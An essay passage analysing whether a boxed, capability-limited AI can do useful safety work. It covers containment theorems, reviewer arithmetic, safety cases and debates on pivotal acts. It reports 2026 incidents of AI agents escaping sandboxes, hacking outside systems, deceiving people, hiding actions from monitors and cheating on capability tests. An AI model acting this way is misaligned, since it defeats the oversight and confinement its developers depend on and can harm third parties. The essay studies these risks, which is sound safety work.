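People can ask a boxed system the same question several times, in separate sessions and different words. Contradictions between the answers make guesses and careless errors easy to spot. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because the system may make the same mistake, or have the same reason to deceive, in every session.

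Adding reviewers involves similar arithmetic. If each reviewer finds a given flaw half the time, and their successes are independent, five reviewers will all miss it only about 3% of the time. Suppose instead that each still finds half of all flaws, but 20% of flaws are invisible to all of them because they learned from the same text. Five reviewers will then miss about 21% of flaws, and a hundred about 20%. Models trained by different developers should share fewer blind spots than copies of one model, and human reviewers may notice things that none of the models do.

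A reviewer rewarded for finding faults is more useful than one asked for an opinion. Leike's second model is rewarded this way, and it searches a whole program so that a person has to judge only the few lines it objects to. It also limits what a hostile author can do, since the author has to hide any flaw from a reviewer about as capable as itself. Miller and colleagues suggest letting a friendly and a hostile chess adviser argue in front of the player, much as in an earlier proposal to use debates between AI systems for safety. The player would have to choose between two arguments, one or both of which they might not understand.

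Someone also has to be able to tell which objections matter. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviews mentioned the hand-picked data that the experts found so damaging, but listed it alongside many minor complaints, and the agent gave them all roughly equal weight. An expert with a day to spend would do well to ask the AI reviewer for the one objection that would overturn the conclusion if true, and then use the day to test it.

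## Does the box hold, and can the ceiling be measured?

Checking a system's answers doesn't protect anyone if the system can affect the world in other ways. The ceiling argument therefore depends on a box that makes takeover hard enough to keep the danger threshold, D, well above the usefulness threshold, U. Developers also have to know where their system stands between the two. A well-known theorem seems to show that no box can be guaranteed to hold, and the events of 2026 seem to show that real boxes leak.

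### The undecidability theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. A journal published a version of the paper in 2021.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve this problem for every program and input. If one could, somebody could write a new program that reads the text of any program, uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

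Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would be just such a procedure:

1. Suppose that Harm(*P*, *x*) always finishes and correctly says, for any program *P* and input *x*, whether running *P* on *x* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, carries out a fixed routine that harms people.
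3. Running *T* does no harm by itself, because *T* is a Turing machine, an abstract computer with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when *T* stops.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. "Yes" means that *T* stops on *I*, and "no" means that it runs forever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

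The argument doesn't require anyone to run HaltHarm. Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as *containable* if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs the answers that Harm would give. They also assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input, so no strategy can contain it in this sense.

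### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single checker that is right about *every* program, so people can still be right about a particular one. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but grants that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is easy to verify and completely controllable. Anyone who wants to contain a particular system needs an argument about that system, and the theorem does not settle whether such an argument exists.

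Real computers also have limited memory, and a computer with *n* bits has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no new input, it must either stop within 2ⁿ steps or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so a big enough checker could find out whether a program stops by watching it run. This is impractical, because even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A time limit is far more useful, because operators who switch the computer off after an hour don't need to know whether the program would have stopped.

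The definition of containment is also unusually demanding, because it requires the strategy to let every harmless program run. The theorem does not apply to a guard that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless. Such a guard will block many harmless programs too, which makes it less useful but no less safe. The proof checker in Yudkowsky's provability oracle works this way.

Most importantly, a box limits what a program can do, so containment doesn't require predicting what the program will do. Step 2 assumes that the program has some instruction that harms people, but a system that can send out only one bit has no such instruction unless the bit itself can do harm. Step 3 even relies on the perfect isolation that a sealed box is supposed to provide.

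Alfonseca and colleagues would reply that isolation gives up the benefits. They argue that a machine for fighting epidemics, poverty or climate change needs powerful sensors and the whole world as its input, so it can't be one of the restricted programs that engineers know how to verify. That is a fair point about a superintelligence managing an epidemic, but a much weaker one about a system that is slightly better than people at proving theorems.

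The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either, and it applies equally to phone software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones every day without any such guarantee. They doubt that people could be as confident in practice about a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on how capable and adaptable the machine would be, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that limits on capability are at best a temporary measure. Supporters of the capability ceiling argument can agree, since their plan needs the box only until the work is done.

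### The incidents of 2026

Whether a particular box holds is therefore a question for engineers. Four incidents in 2026 bear on it:

- In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in a breach that Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes as serious but limited in its immediate consequences.
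- On 30 July, Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.
- In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its tests, some of them aimed at deceiving real people, and that it had found no resulting harm.
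- On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training in a supposedly offline environment reached an outside chatbot, after which OpenAI paused training with tools for its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after barring internet access and testing its defences. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. No court has tested the claim, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email but had never run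 them.

A United Nations scientific panel defines *loss of control* as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Several of these incidents came close to meeting that definition or met it for a while, but none was a takeover, because people regained control.

### From a test environment to a sealed box

These environments failed in different ways, and some barely confined their agents. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to see what they could do under realistic conditions. It says that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox that isolated them from its other systems. The incident is therefore evidence of how agents behave when they have a way out, but weak evidence of how well confinement works.

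Other environments were not properly sealed in the first place. Irregular, an Israeli security company, oversaw tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google hacked outside systems. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames a configuration error and denies that the models subverted the safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He has published few technical details, so outsiders cannot easily check this. The July attack on Hugging Face is more worrying because the models did defeat their containment.

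Developers could build a much better box for research than an ordinary test environment, where software filters messages and one wrong setting can let everything through. A computer without network hardware, in a locked room like the one designed for BoMAI, has no such setting. A theorem prover also doesn't need the realistic internet that is useful in a test of hacking ability. Leaks from ordinary test environments are therefore weak evidence that an isolated computer of this kind would leak.

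These incidents are stronger evidence about the organisations that would have to build and run the box. OpenAI had tightened its security after July, but the September model still got out. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their environments. The agents escaped and reached the internet by using previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration. OpenAI fixed these problems and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is encouraging, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that no route existed.

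METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, also found weaknesses. They reported on 22 October that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, neither organisation had verified the fixes.

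An escape can also continue after it is detected. On 20 September, a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and nobody stopped it by hand for about two and a half hours. In that time, a system that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could do more than ten days' worth of human thinking.

AISI concludes that its agents were trying to finish a difficult task, which errors in the instructions sometimes made harder. Hostile aims do not seem to have caused any of these incidents, so developers of a boxed research system can't assume that only a power-seeking system will probe its confinement. An unsolved research problem will put the same pressure on a persistent system as AISI's hardest challenges did. However, the agents in these incidents mostly made little effort to hide, and a system that planned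 its escape over months would be harder to catch.

AISI found that an agent left public messages and materials that later agents discovered and used, so earlier runs influenced later ones that the testers had treated as separate. A laboratory that runs a thousand copies in separate boxes therefore has to make sure that they cannot leave anything for one another, including in the shared files and results that make a team of copies useful.

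An AI system that escapes gains access to money, computers and people, but it still has to turn these into lasting power. The agents that got out in 2026 did not do so, and we can't tell from the incidents whether they were too weak or never tried. The incidents do suggest that developers should not count much on an ordinary test environment when they estimate D.

### Reading a model's ability

To use an estimate of D, developers also need to know how capable their model is. The best-known measure of general ability at long tasks is METR's *time horizon*. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

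In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden strategies. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
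| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Part of the problem is that the collection has too few hard tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so one or two results can change an estimate a lot.

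METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for estimating whether a model can do useful work, because an employer gains nothing from a program that only appears to pass its tests. It makes less sense for estimating danger, because a model that gets round the rules of a test has shown some of the skill it would need to get round the rules of a box. A cautious developer would therefore compare the lowest estimate with U and the highest with D. For GPT-5.6 Sol, those estimates are so far apart that almost no window between U and D would contain both.

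Results also depend on the *harness*, the software that manages a model's memory and tools. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 3 September 2026) reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive environments that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies. The higher score matters more for a capability ceiling, but it shows only what the model can do with the best harness tried so far.

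Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised action in only one of 35 runs. If that was its true rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have missed the behaviour about three times out of four. The other nine affected runs were all among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, so even a small test would probably have revealed the problem in that model.

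Models can also recognise that they are in a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and the model that escaped in September guessed which public benchmark its task came from, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports. A model that knows this may hold back, as the models that gave wrong answers on purpose did. It may also behave worse than usual because it thinks nothing is real. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and calls the evidence mixed. A test may therefore show less capability or worse behaviour than the model would show in real use, and repeating the test won't remove this uncertainty.

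### Safety cases that rest on inability

Despite these problems, METR reached a judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR had focused on ability because it thinks limited ability is the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control in current models. It expects models' aims to matter more as ability grows.

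A *safety case* is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability case is the argument that the system could not cause the harm in question even if it tried, which is the ceiling argument applied to one model. It has to establish what the harm would require, that the model fails at some necessary step, and that the tests brought out everything the model can do. It also needs a margin for whatever the tests left out, such as a better harness or more copies of the model.

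An imprecise estimate is good enough while the whole range lies far below the threshold, as it did for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR put that model's time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, but METR could still call the model a low-risk improvement because it had judged that modest advances on the previous model were unlikely to be dangerous. Developers need more precise measurements as models approach the threshold, but METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol were much less precise.

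OpenAI's classifications show how quickly an inability case can expire. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous ability in several fields, with "Critical" above "High". In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Both classifications concern cybersecurity, so they do not locate D, but breaking into computers is one of the more obvious skills a takeover might require.

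OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the model crossed the threshold, but limited access to its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Once a developer can no longer say that a model is unable to do harm, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would stop the model or that the model would not try.

OpenAI's argument for the September training run was of the first kind. The company says its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second held up fairly well, since an alert did reach a reviewer, but the argument also depended on someone or something stopping the run promptly, and that did not happen.

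Arguments from safeguards are harder to maintain than arguments from inability. Evidence that a model can't write a working attack holds wherever people run that model, at least until someone improves its tools, but evidence about safeguards covers only one arrangement of computers, monitors and staff, and a routine software update can invalidate it. OpenAI's break-out exercise was the right kind of test because it set capable agents against the whole arrangement. But testing with current agents can't show what the next generation would find, so OpenAI would have to repeat the exercise for each stronger model, ideally with attackers at least as capable as that model.

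Arguments about motives are also difficult because a model that behaves well may only have learned to avoid detection. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become *more* concerned. Developers would then need access to a model's internals or its training history to tell whether it had improved or learned to hide its misbehaviour.

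A model can cross one of these thresholds and still be under the capability ceiling, because good safeguards raise D. But after it crosses, people are relying on the box rather than on a fact about the model, so they can trust the ceiling only as much as they trust the most recent inspection of the box.

### How long the window lasts

In the invented example of linked skills, the window ran from 70 to 85 points of research skill. If the best models improve by 15 points a year, they will cross it in twelve months.

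Measurement error makes it shorter. With an error of 5 points either way, only scores from 75 to 80 are surely useful and surely safe, and at 15 points a year that range lasts four months. For a window *w* points wide, an error of *e* points either way and progress of *r* points a year, the usable time in years is

(*w* − 2*e*) ÷ *r*.

The error counts twice because it eats into the window from both ends. Faster progress and worse measurement therefore have different effects. Doubling the speed halves the time, but an error only half as large again removes it altogether:

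| Assumptions | Scores that are surely useful and safe | Usable time |
|---|---|---|
| No error, 15 points a year | 70 to 85 | 12 months |
| Error of 5 points, 15 points a year | 75 to 80 | 4 months |
| Error of 5 points, 30 points a year | 75 to 80 | 2 months |
| Error of 7.5 points, any speed | 77.5 only | None |

Real progress also comes in steps. A laboratory that finishes a new model every six months would gain 7.5 points each time, which is more than the 5-point range. If one model scored 74, the next would score 81.5, and the laboratory would never have a model it could be sure about. With steps of that size, about one laboratory in three would miss the range. A laboratory could save intermediate versions during training and test those, but only if it looked for the range before passing it.

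The work can take longer than these months, because a trained model doesn't improve by itself. A laboratory could stop at 78 and use that model for ten years, unless someone else's stronger model made the exercise pointless. The model could still become more dangerous in that time, because a better harness can add a great deal of ability without any training. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from the same model on the same day with different harnesses. A laboratory that stops at 78 therefore has to control what it builds around the model as strictly as the model itself.

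The example also assumes that developers know exactly where the danger begins. Suppose they can estimate D only to within 5 points, so it could be anywhere from 80 to 90. To be safe, a model's true capability must then be below 80, and because its score may be 5 points too low, the score must not exceed 75. A useful model still has to score at least 75, so 75 is the only score that ensures a model is both safe and useful. Expecting to estimate D to within 5 points is also very optimistic. Researchers can improve a test of research skill by comparing its results with real research, but nobody has observed a takeover that could be used to check an estimate of D.

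## Does useful work require a dangerous system?

The usefulness threshold, U, may be at or above the danger threshold, D, for the work that proponents of a capability ceiling most want done. Critics say that any AI able to do that work could already take over, and that the work a weaker AI can do would not make anyone much safer.

### An AI that could solve alignment

Joe Rogero made the first of these objections on LessWrong in 2025, in response to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In it, AI systems outdo the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research done on computers. Rogero calls this an extreme level of competence. Because today's models are also fast and run in huge numbers, he thinks this competence might be enough for takeover by itself.

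He also expects the system to work out that its aims differ from its developers' aims. All instructions contain conflicts that the system has to resolve. If developers told it to consult a person about every trade-off, it would never get anything done, and if they told it to ask only about the important ones, it would have to judge which were important. A system that can reconcile other people's competing wishes can probably examine its own. Alignment research makes this discovery more likely, because the system would spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs want and why.

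Rogero quotes a colleague on how narrow the suitable range of ability is. The system would have to be able to solve alignment but unable to defeat humanity or to design a successor that could. The second condition matters because alignment research requires knowing a lot about how to build AIs, and a takeover by a successor (a failure of premise 5) would be just as bad. Even if the right level of ability exists, Rogero expects the leading laboratories to pass it without stopping.

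The point about self-knowledge weakens the ceiling argument less than the point about ability. One reader answered that he had never imagined the AI would be unaware of its misalignment, and that the plan was to get useful work out of it anyway. Whether the window exists depends only on what the system is able to do, and knowing that it has other aims doesn't make it able to take over. That knowledge does give it a reason to sabotage its work, so this part of the objection applies to premise 5.

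### Where Rogero and Greenblatt disagree

Greenblatt accepts much of this. He says that if people handed all of safety research to AI systems, those systems would be able to take over "almost by definition". So neither man thinks that AIs too weak to rebel could fully automate the research.

Greenblatt and Rogero disagree about smaller jobs. Greenblatt thinks people can get a lot of useful labour out of weaker systems while keeping them under control, and would use that labour to align the stronger systems that later run the research. He thinks systems only just good enough to run that research may be much easier to align than systems far beyond human ability. Rogero doesn't believe an AI can make meaningful progress on alignment before it is catastrophically dangerous.

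They also set different standards for alignment. For Rogero, an aligned system steers entirely towards human values and would still do so after reflecting on them. He thinks anyone who could reliably build a weak AI like that would understand minds well enough to build a strong aligned one, and that partial alignment adds almost no safety. Greenblatt only asks that the system robustly pursue its intended aims in practice while people rely on it for safety research and for managing the situation. He thinks it reasonably likely that AIs at this level won't scheme, even without a major advance in controlling their goals. Rogero replies that people who could build a powerful system without misaligned goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment. That follows on Rogero's standard but not on Greenblatt's, because a system could be trustworthy enough to do research while the harder problem of aligning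 a superintelligence remains unsolved.

The capability ceiling therefore covers only the first stage of Greenblatt's plan. In the second stage, people rely on the system's motives, so his plan doesn't support the hope that an AI too weak to be dangerous will finish the work.

How much partial help is worth depends on what it leaves for people to do. Suppose a job would take people *T* years, and AI can do a share *p* of it *s* times as fast. If people do the rest at their usual speed, the job takes

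*T* × [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*] years.

If AI does 80% of a ten-year job 20 times as fast, the job takes 2.4 years. An infinitely fast AI would only reduce this to two years. One of Rogero's readers compared alignment to digging through sand that may have bedrock beneath it. The sand is a large number of small problems that enough work will solve, and the bedrock is a problem that only a breakthrough could solve. If there is bedrock, the controlled AIs would help people reach it sooner but then be of little use.

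Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives a reason to think that U is no higher than D for a slightly smaller job. His milestone is an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, perhaps under human supervision. He expects any AI that could cause a loss of control to be capable of such research, and notes that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. There would then probably be a period before any takeover when somebody had an AI that *could* do the work. This expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't show a gap between the thresholds, and it could be wrong if many AIs could take over using ordinary hacking and persuasion skills.

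### Weak systems and pivotal acts

Yudkowsky grants that a weak system can be safe, but objects that building one leaves everyone else free to build a strong one. In a 2022 essay, which now appears in edited form as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he writes that a sponge is very safe too, but building one won't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

He therefore asks what *pivotal act* a system could perform, meaning a deed large enough to end the danger that someone else builds an uncontrolled AI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the processors that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. His argument that no weak system could perform a pivotal act runs roughly as follows:

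1. If people could end the danger without a more capable AI, they could do it now.
2. They can't, because other actors of about the same strength don't want them to.
3. They therefore need an AI that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves.
4. An AI that can do such things is not safe merely because it is weak.

Step 3 leaves out work that people know how to do but can't do because it would take too long. For example, experts know how to prove that a program meets its specification, but there are far too few of them to do this for most of the world's software. An AI could help a lot just by doing the same work faster.

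An anonymous participant proposed something similar in a 2021 online chat with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later published. Developers would build a separate box for each well-specified kind of work, and reviewers would approve an action only if they understood why it was good. AI would speed up the engineering that people already know how to check. Yudkowsky replied that nothing people can do with such an AI is powerful enough to save the world. When the participant persisted, Yudkowsky argued that the careful method would still need fifty years of ordinary research when somebody with stolen code ended the world the easy way. He estimated that the next developer would be three months to two years behind the first.

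To fit fifty years of work into two, people could do at most 4% of it at human speed, no matter how fast the AI did the rest. But these numbers are guesses, and the careful method would look more practical if much less work were necessary.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the opportunities for easy growth that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit. None of these contributions has to be decisive on its own. He expects AI to suggest research ideas, find problems with them and propose repairs well before it can double the pace of AI research. By then, he thinks, it will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He also thinks governments would correctly see a laboratory powerful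 enough for Yudkowsky's kind of pivotal act as a threat to their existence, so ordinary policy work has a better chance.

This is a good answer to the demand for a single act, but the small improvements together must still be enough before the least careful developer builds a dangerous system. Christiano accepts that AI also brings dangerous systems closer, and that it might fail to solve alignment just as people had. He is also describing what *aligned* systems could contribute. Of these contributions, demonstrations of risk would probably lose the least value if the system were not fully aligned, because other people could repeat them.

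### From theorems to a ban

Yudkowsky said that if people could save the world just by getting an AI to output a machine-readable proof, he would immediately make that his line of research. He imagined, for example, aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a proof of a famous conjecture. A weak AI might be able to prove hard theorems by searching through a huge store of shallow patterns, without thinking about mathematics as deeply as people do.

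*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to find a use for such a system that doesn't need the aliens. The plan has three steps:

1. Use the AI to make $100 billion or more by solving formally stated problems in fields such as finance, computer science and materials science.
2. Spend the money on an international organisation that looks for dangerous AI research. The post puts the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA, two American intelligence agencies, at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years.
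3. Persuade developers to stop, win support for an international ban, and perhaps supply the most powerful computer hardware only to cloud providers under heavy monitoring.

The first step is plausible but harder than it sounds. An AI can prove that a trading method is best under certain assumptions, but it can't prove that next year's market will satisfy them. OpenAI's results in 2026 show that machines can now prove theorems of the required difficulty, but not that the shallow, single-purpose prover Yudkowsky had in mind is possible, or that theorems of this kind are worth $100 billion.

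One reader objected that this was two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with it. The plan's author agreed, and thought that persuading a very rich person to pay might be more likely to work. That person could start without waiting for the AI.

The third step is the weakest, and the author admits to spending much less time on it. The AI contributes almost nothing here, because a valid proof can't make a government trust a new organisation or give up its own research. The second step, which would use the AI to attack common forms of encryption and find unknown flaws in software, makes the third even harder. Governments would probably regard an organisation that did this as a hostile intelligence service, and the plan needs their consent. The complaint that researchers seldom have a precise theorem to submit to the provability oracle applies even more strongly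 to diplomacy.

### What several years of near-human AI would change

Making many smaller contributions would take time as well as ability. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", nearly the same as the window, where AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but unable to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken. He contrasts this with a "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. He is unsure whether a sweet spot exists, whether it would last long enough to matter, or whether people could get the AIs to use their abilities well while it lasted.

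Carlsmith's account makes the ceiling argument easier to defend in one respect, because different kinds of safety work may need different levels of ability. Helping rival developers reach an agreement, for example, might take less than alignment research. If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, it makes sense to do so inside the sweet spot, where each extra month brings the most help. But he adds that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races to the edge of danger and promises to slow down at the last moment.

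An essay that MIRI published in 2025 claimed that AI vastly outstrips people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. In the comments, critics, some of them from Redwood Research, replied that this was false for chess, Go and programming. Chess programs took about forty years to get from human-comparable play to seriously superhuman play. A defender of the essay agreed that the wording was exaggerated, but said that once AI becomes competitive, people usually stop being able to compete within a few years.

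The critics thought those years could matter a great deal. People would have an obvious warning, and they could study when misalignment arises, get near-human AIs to do safety research, and use them to guard against stronger ones. One critic estimated that three years of this would make takeover about a third as likely. Another gave a 60% chance that AIs wouldn't scheme until somewhat after they outdid the best human experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35% chance that this would happen, that people would have a decent amount of time at that level, and that they would successfully hand alignment work to AI. MIRI's side thought the hopeful scenarios would tend to fail together, so adding up their chances would overstate the odds of a good outcome.

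One defender compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. However long people spend with a baby dragon, they won't find out whether their methods work on a dragon that can burn the city until they have one. If 24 things change between a system that can't take over and one that can, and people see early signs of 12 and imagine another 6, they still haven't prepared for the remaining 6.

A critic replied that a difference between two situations proves little by itself, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He agreed that the move to more powerful AI is frightening if the AI is an adversary that behaves well only until it can take over. But he saw no reason why methods for preventing scheming would fail just when takeover becomes possible.

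Both sides have a point, which means the ceiling argument depends partly on the AI's motives. People would learn much more about stronger AIs from a few years with near-human ones if the near-human ones were not scheming. One common plan for automating alignment research, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* criticises, includes confirming that the research agents are not scheming. Other kinds of work, such as proving that software is secure, depend much less on whether the AI is scheming.

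### Software, medicine and alignment compared

The objections therefore apply with different force to different tasks:

| Task | Ability needed | How people check the result | What success would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Writing proofs and repairing code | A proof checker, once people have agreed on a specification | Computers that are harder for an AI to break into |
| Medical research | From ranking compounds to planning a whole research programme | Laboratory experiments and clinical trials | Better treatments, with little direct effect on the danger from AI |
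| Parts of alignment research | Designing and running experiments on AI models | Scores and experiments, for failures that people can measure | Fewer known faults and better tools for studying AI |
| All of alignment research | At least top-expert ability in several fields | Partly expert judgement, with no safe direct test | Safe use of much stronger AI |

Verified software best fits the ceiling argument, because the system doesn't need knowledge of people and a proof checker can reject its bad work. Carlsmith suggests that if AI could formally verify enough code as secure, it could radically improve cybersecurity worldwide. That would raise D for every later system. But a system that can find and repair software flaws well also has much of the skill needed to attack software, so the system still needs a strong box. Verified software also wouldn't stop an AI from persuading an employee to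 help it.

Confinement causes longer delays in medicine because the AI can't do laboratory work, so people have to run each experiment and report the result. Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop and trials account for seven of them. Even if an AI did all the other work instantly, the treatment would still take seven years. Experiments and trials are slow, but they test a proposal much more reliably than asking whether it sounds convincing. Developers would also have to control what the system learned about dangerous biology, which is harder in a broad research programme than in a narrow task like ranking compounds.

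Medical research could save many lives without preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. It might help prevent this indirectly, by making people better at alignment research. In early 2024, two of MIRI's leaders held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability, but pursue cognitive enhancement instead. Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement and on using AI to speed it up, but he worries that relying on enhancement would require slowing AI development for longer than people are likely to manage.

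Greenblatt and Rogero disagree over the distinction between the parts of alignment research and the whole. A laboratory could collect many results on measurable failures under a capability ceiling and still lack a trustworthy argument about a much stronger system.

Useful work does not always require a dangerous system, but the argument for this is weakest for the task that would do most to end the danger. Verified software is a partial exception because it is relatively easy to check and would make it harder for an AI to take over. It would still fail Yudkowsky's test, because it would not stop a rival from building an uncontrolled AI.

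### Staying in the box while others compete

A laboratory that confines its system gives up speed and income. Every answer has to pass through a checker or a reviewer, while a competitor's agent can run a program, read the error and try again within seconds. For some uses, people are too slow to approve each decision. Trading programs act within fractions of a second, and some missile defence systems give their operators only seconds to accept or reject a plan. People may also want to release a system for non-commercial reasons. A dying person, or a government losing a war, might think a small chance of help from an unconfined AI was worth the risk.

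Confining one system also doesn't protect anyone from the others. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a capable system from confinement in a given year, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would do so. In reality, the first release would put pressure on the other laboratories to follow. One participant in the debate suspected that Yudkowsky's real objection was that aligned systems could not compete, and thought Yudkowsky should argue for that directly instead of speculating about pivotal acts. That seems right, because competition makes a capability ceiling harder to maintain even if no pivotal act is necessary.

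Using AI to do research may make the problem worse. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI helps build more capable AI and another in which safe AI helps people make the next systems safe. In the 2026 talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen argues that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment, and that oversight will break down at scale. One reason, given in a comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that people can judge progress in capabilities by fairly objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from a failed attempt, while judgements about alignment depend on fallible people.

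The earlier formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose people working without AI would need ten years to build a dangerous system and ten years to learn how to make it safe. Now suppose AI can do 95% of the capabilities work but only 80% of the safety work, and does its share of each 20 times as fast as people would. The dangerous system then arrives after about one year, but the safety work takes 2.4 years. Without AI, both would have been finished at the same time. With it, the safety work is finished almost a year and a half too late.

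### Research and restraint in 2026

Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures published on 17 September and reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

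The figures measure who does the work, not how much faster it gets done or how good it is. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that no standard method exists for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. Still, it is hard to argue that an AI must be able to take over before it can do useful research. Claude's work at Anthropic is useful and no takeover has followed, although that alone doesn't prove that the models couldn't achieve one.

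The same figures support Rogero's prediction that laboratories would not stop at this level. During one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. But even by the higher figure, other research received about seven times as much computing power as safety work.

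Anthropic's arrangement is also very different from a sealed box. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, which works out to over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions in August. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received only about 50 of the most serious cases. At this scale, safety depends largely on whether the automatic monitors detect trouble.

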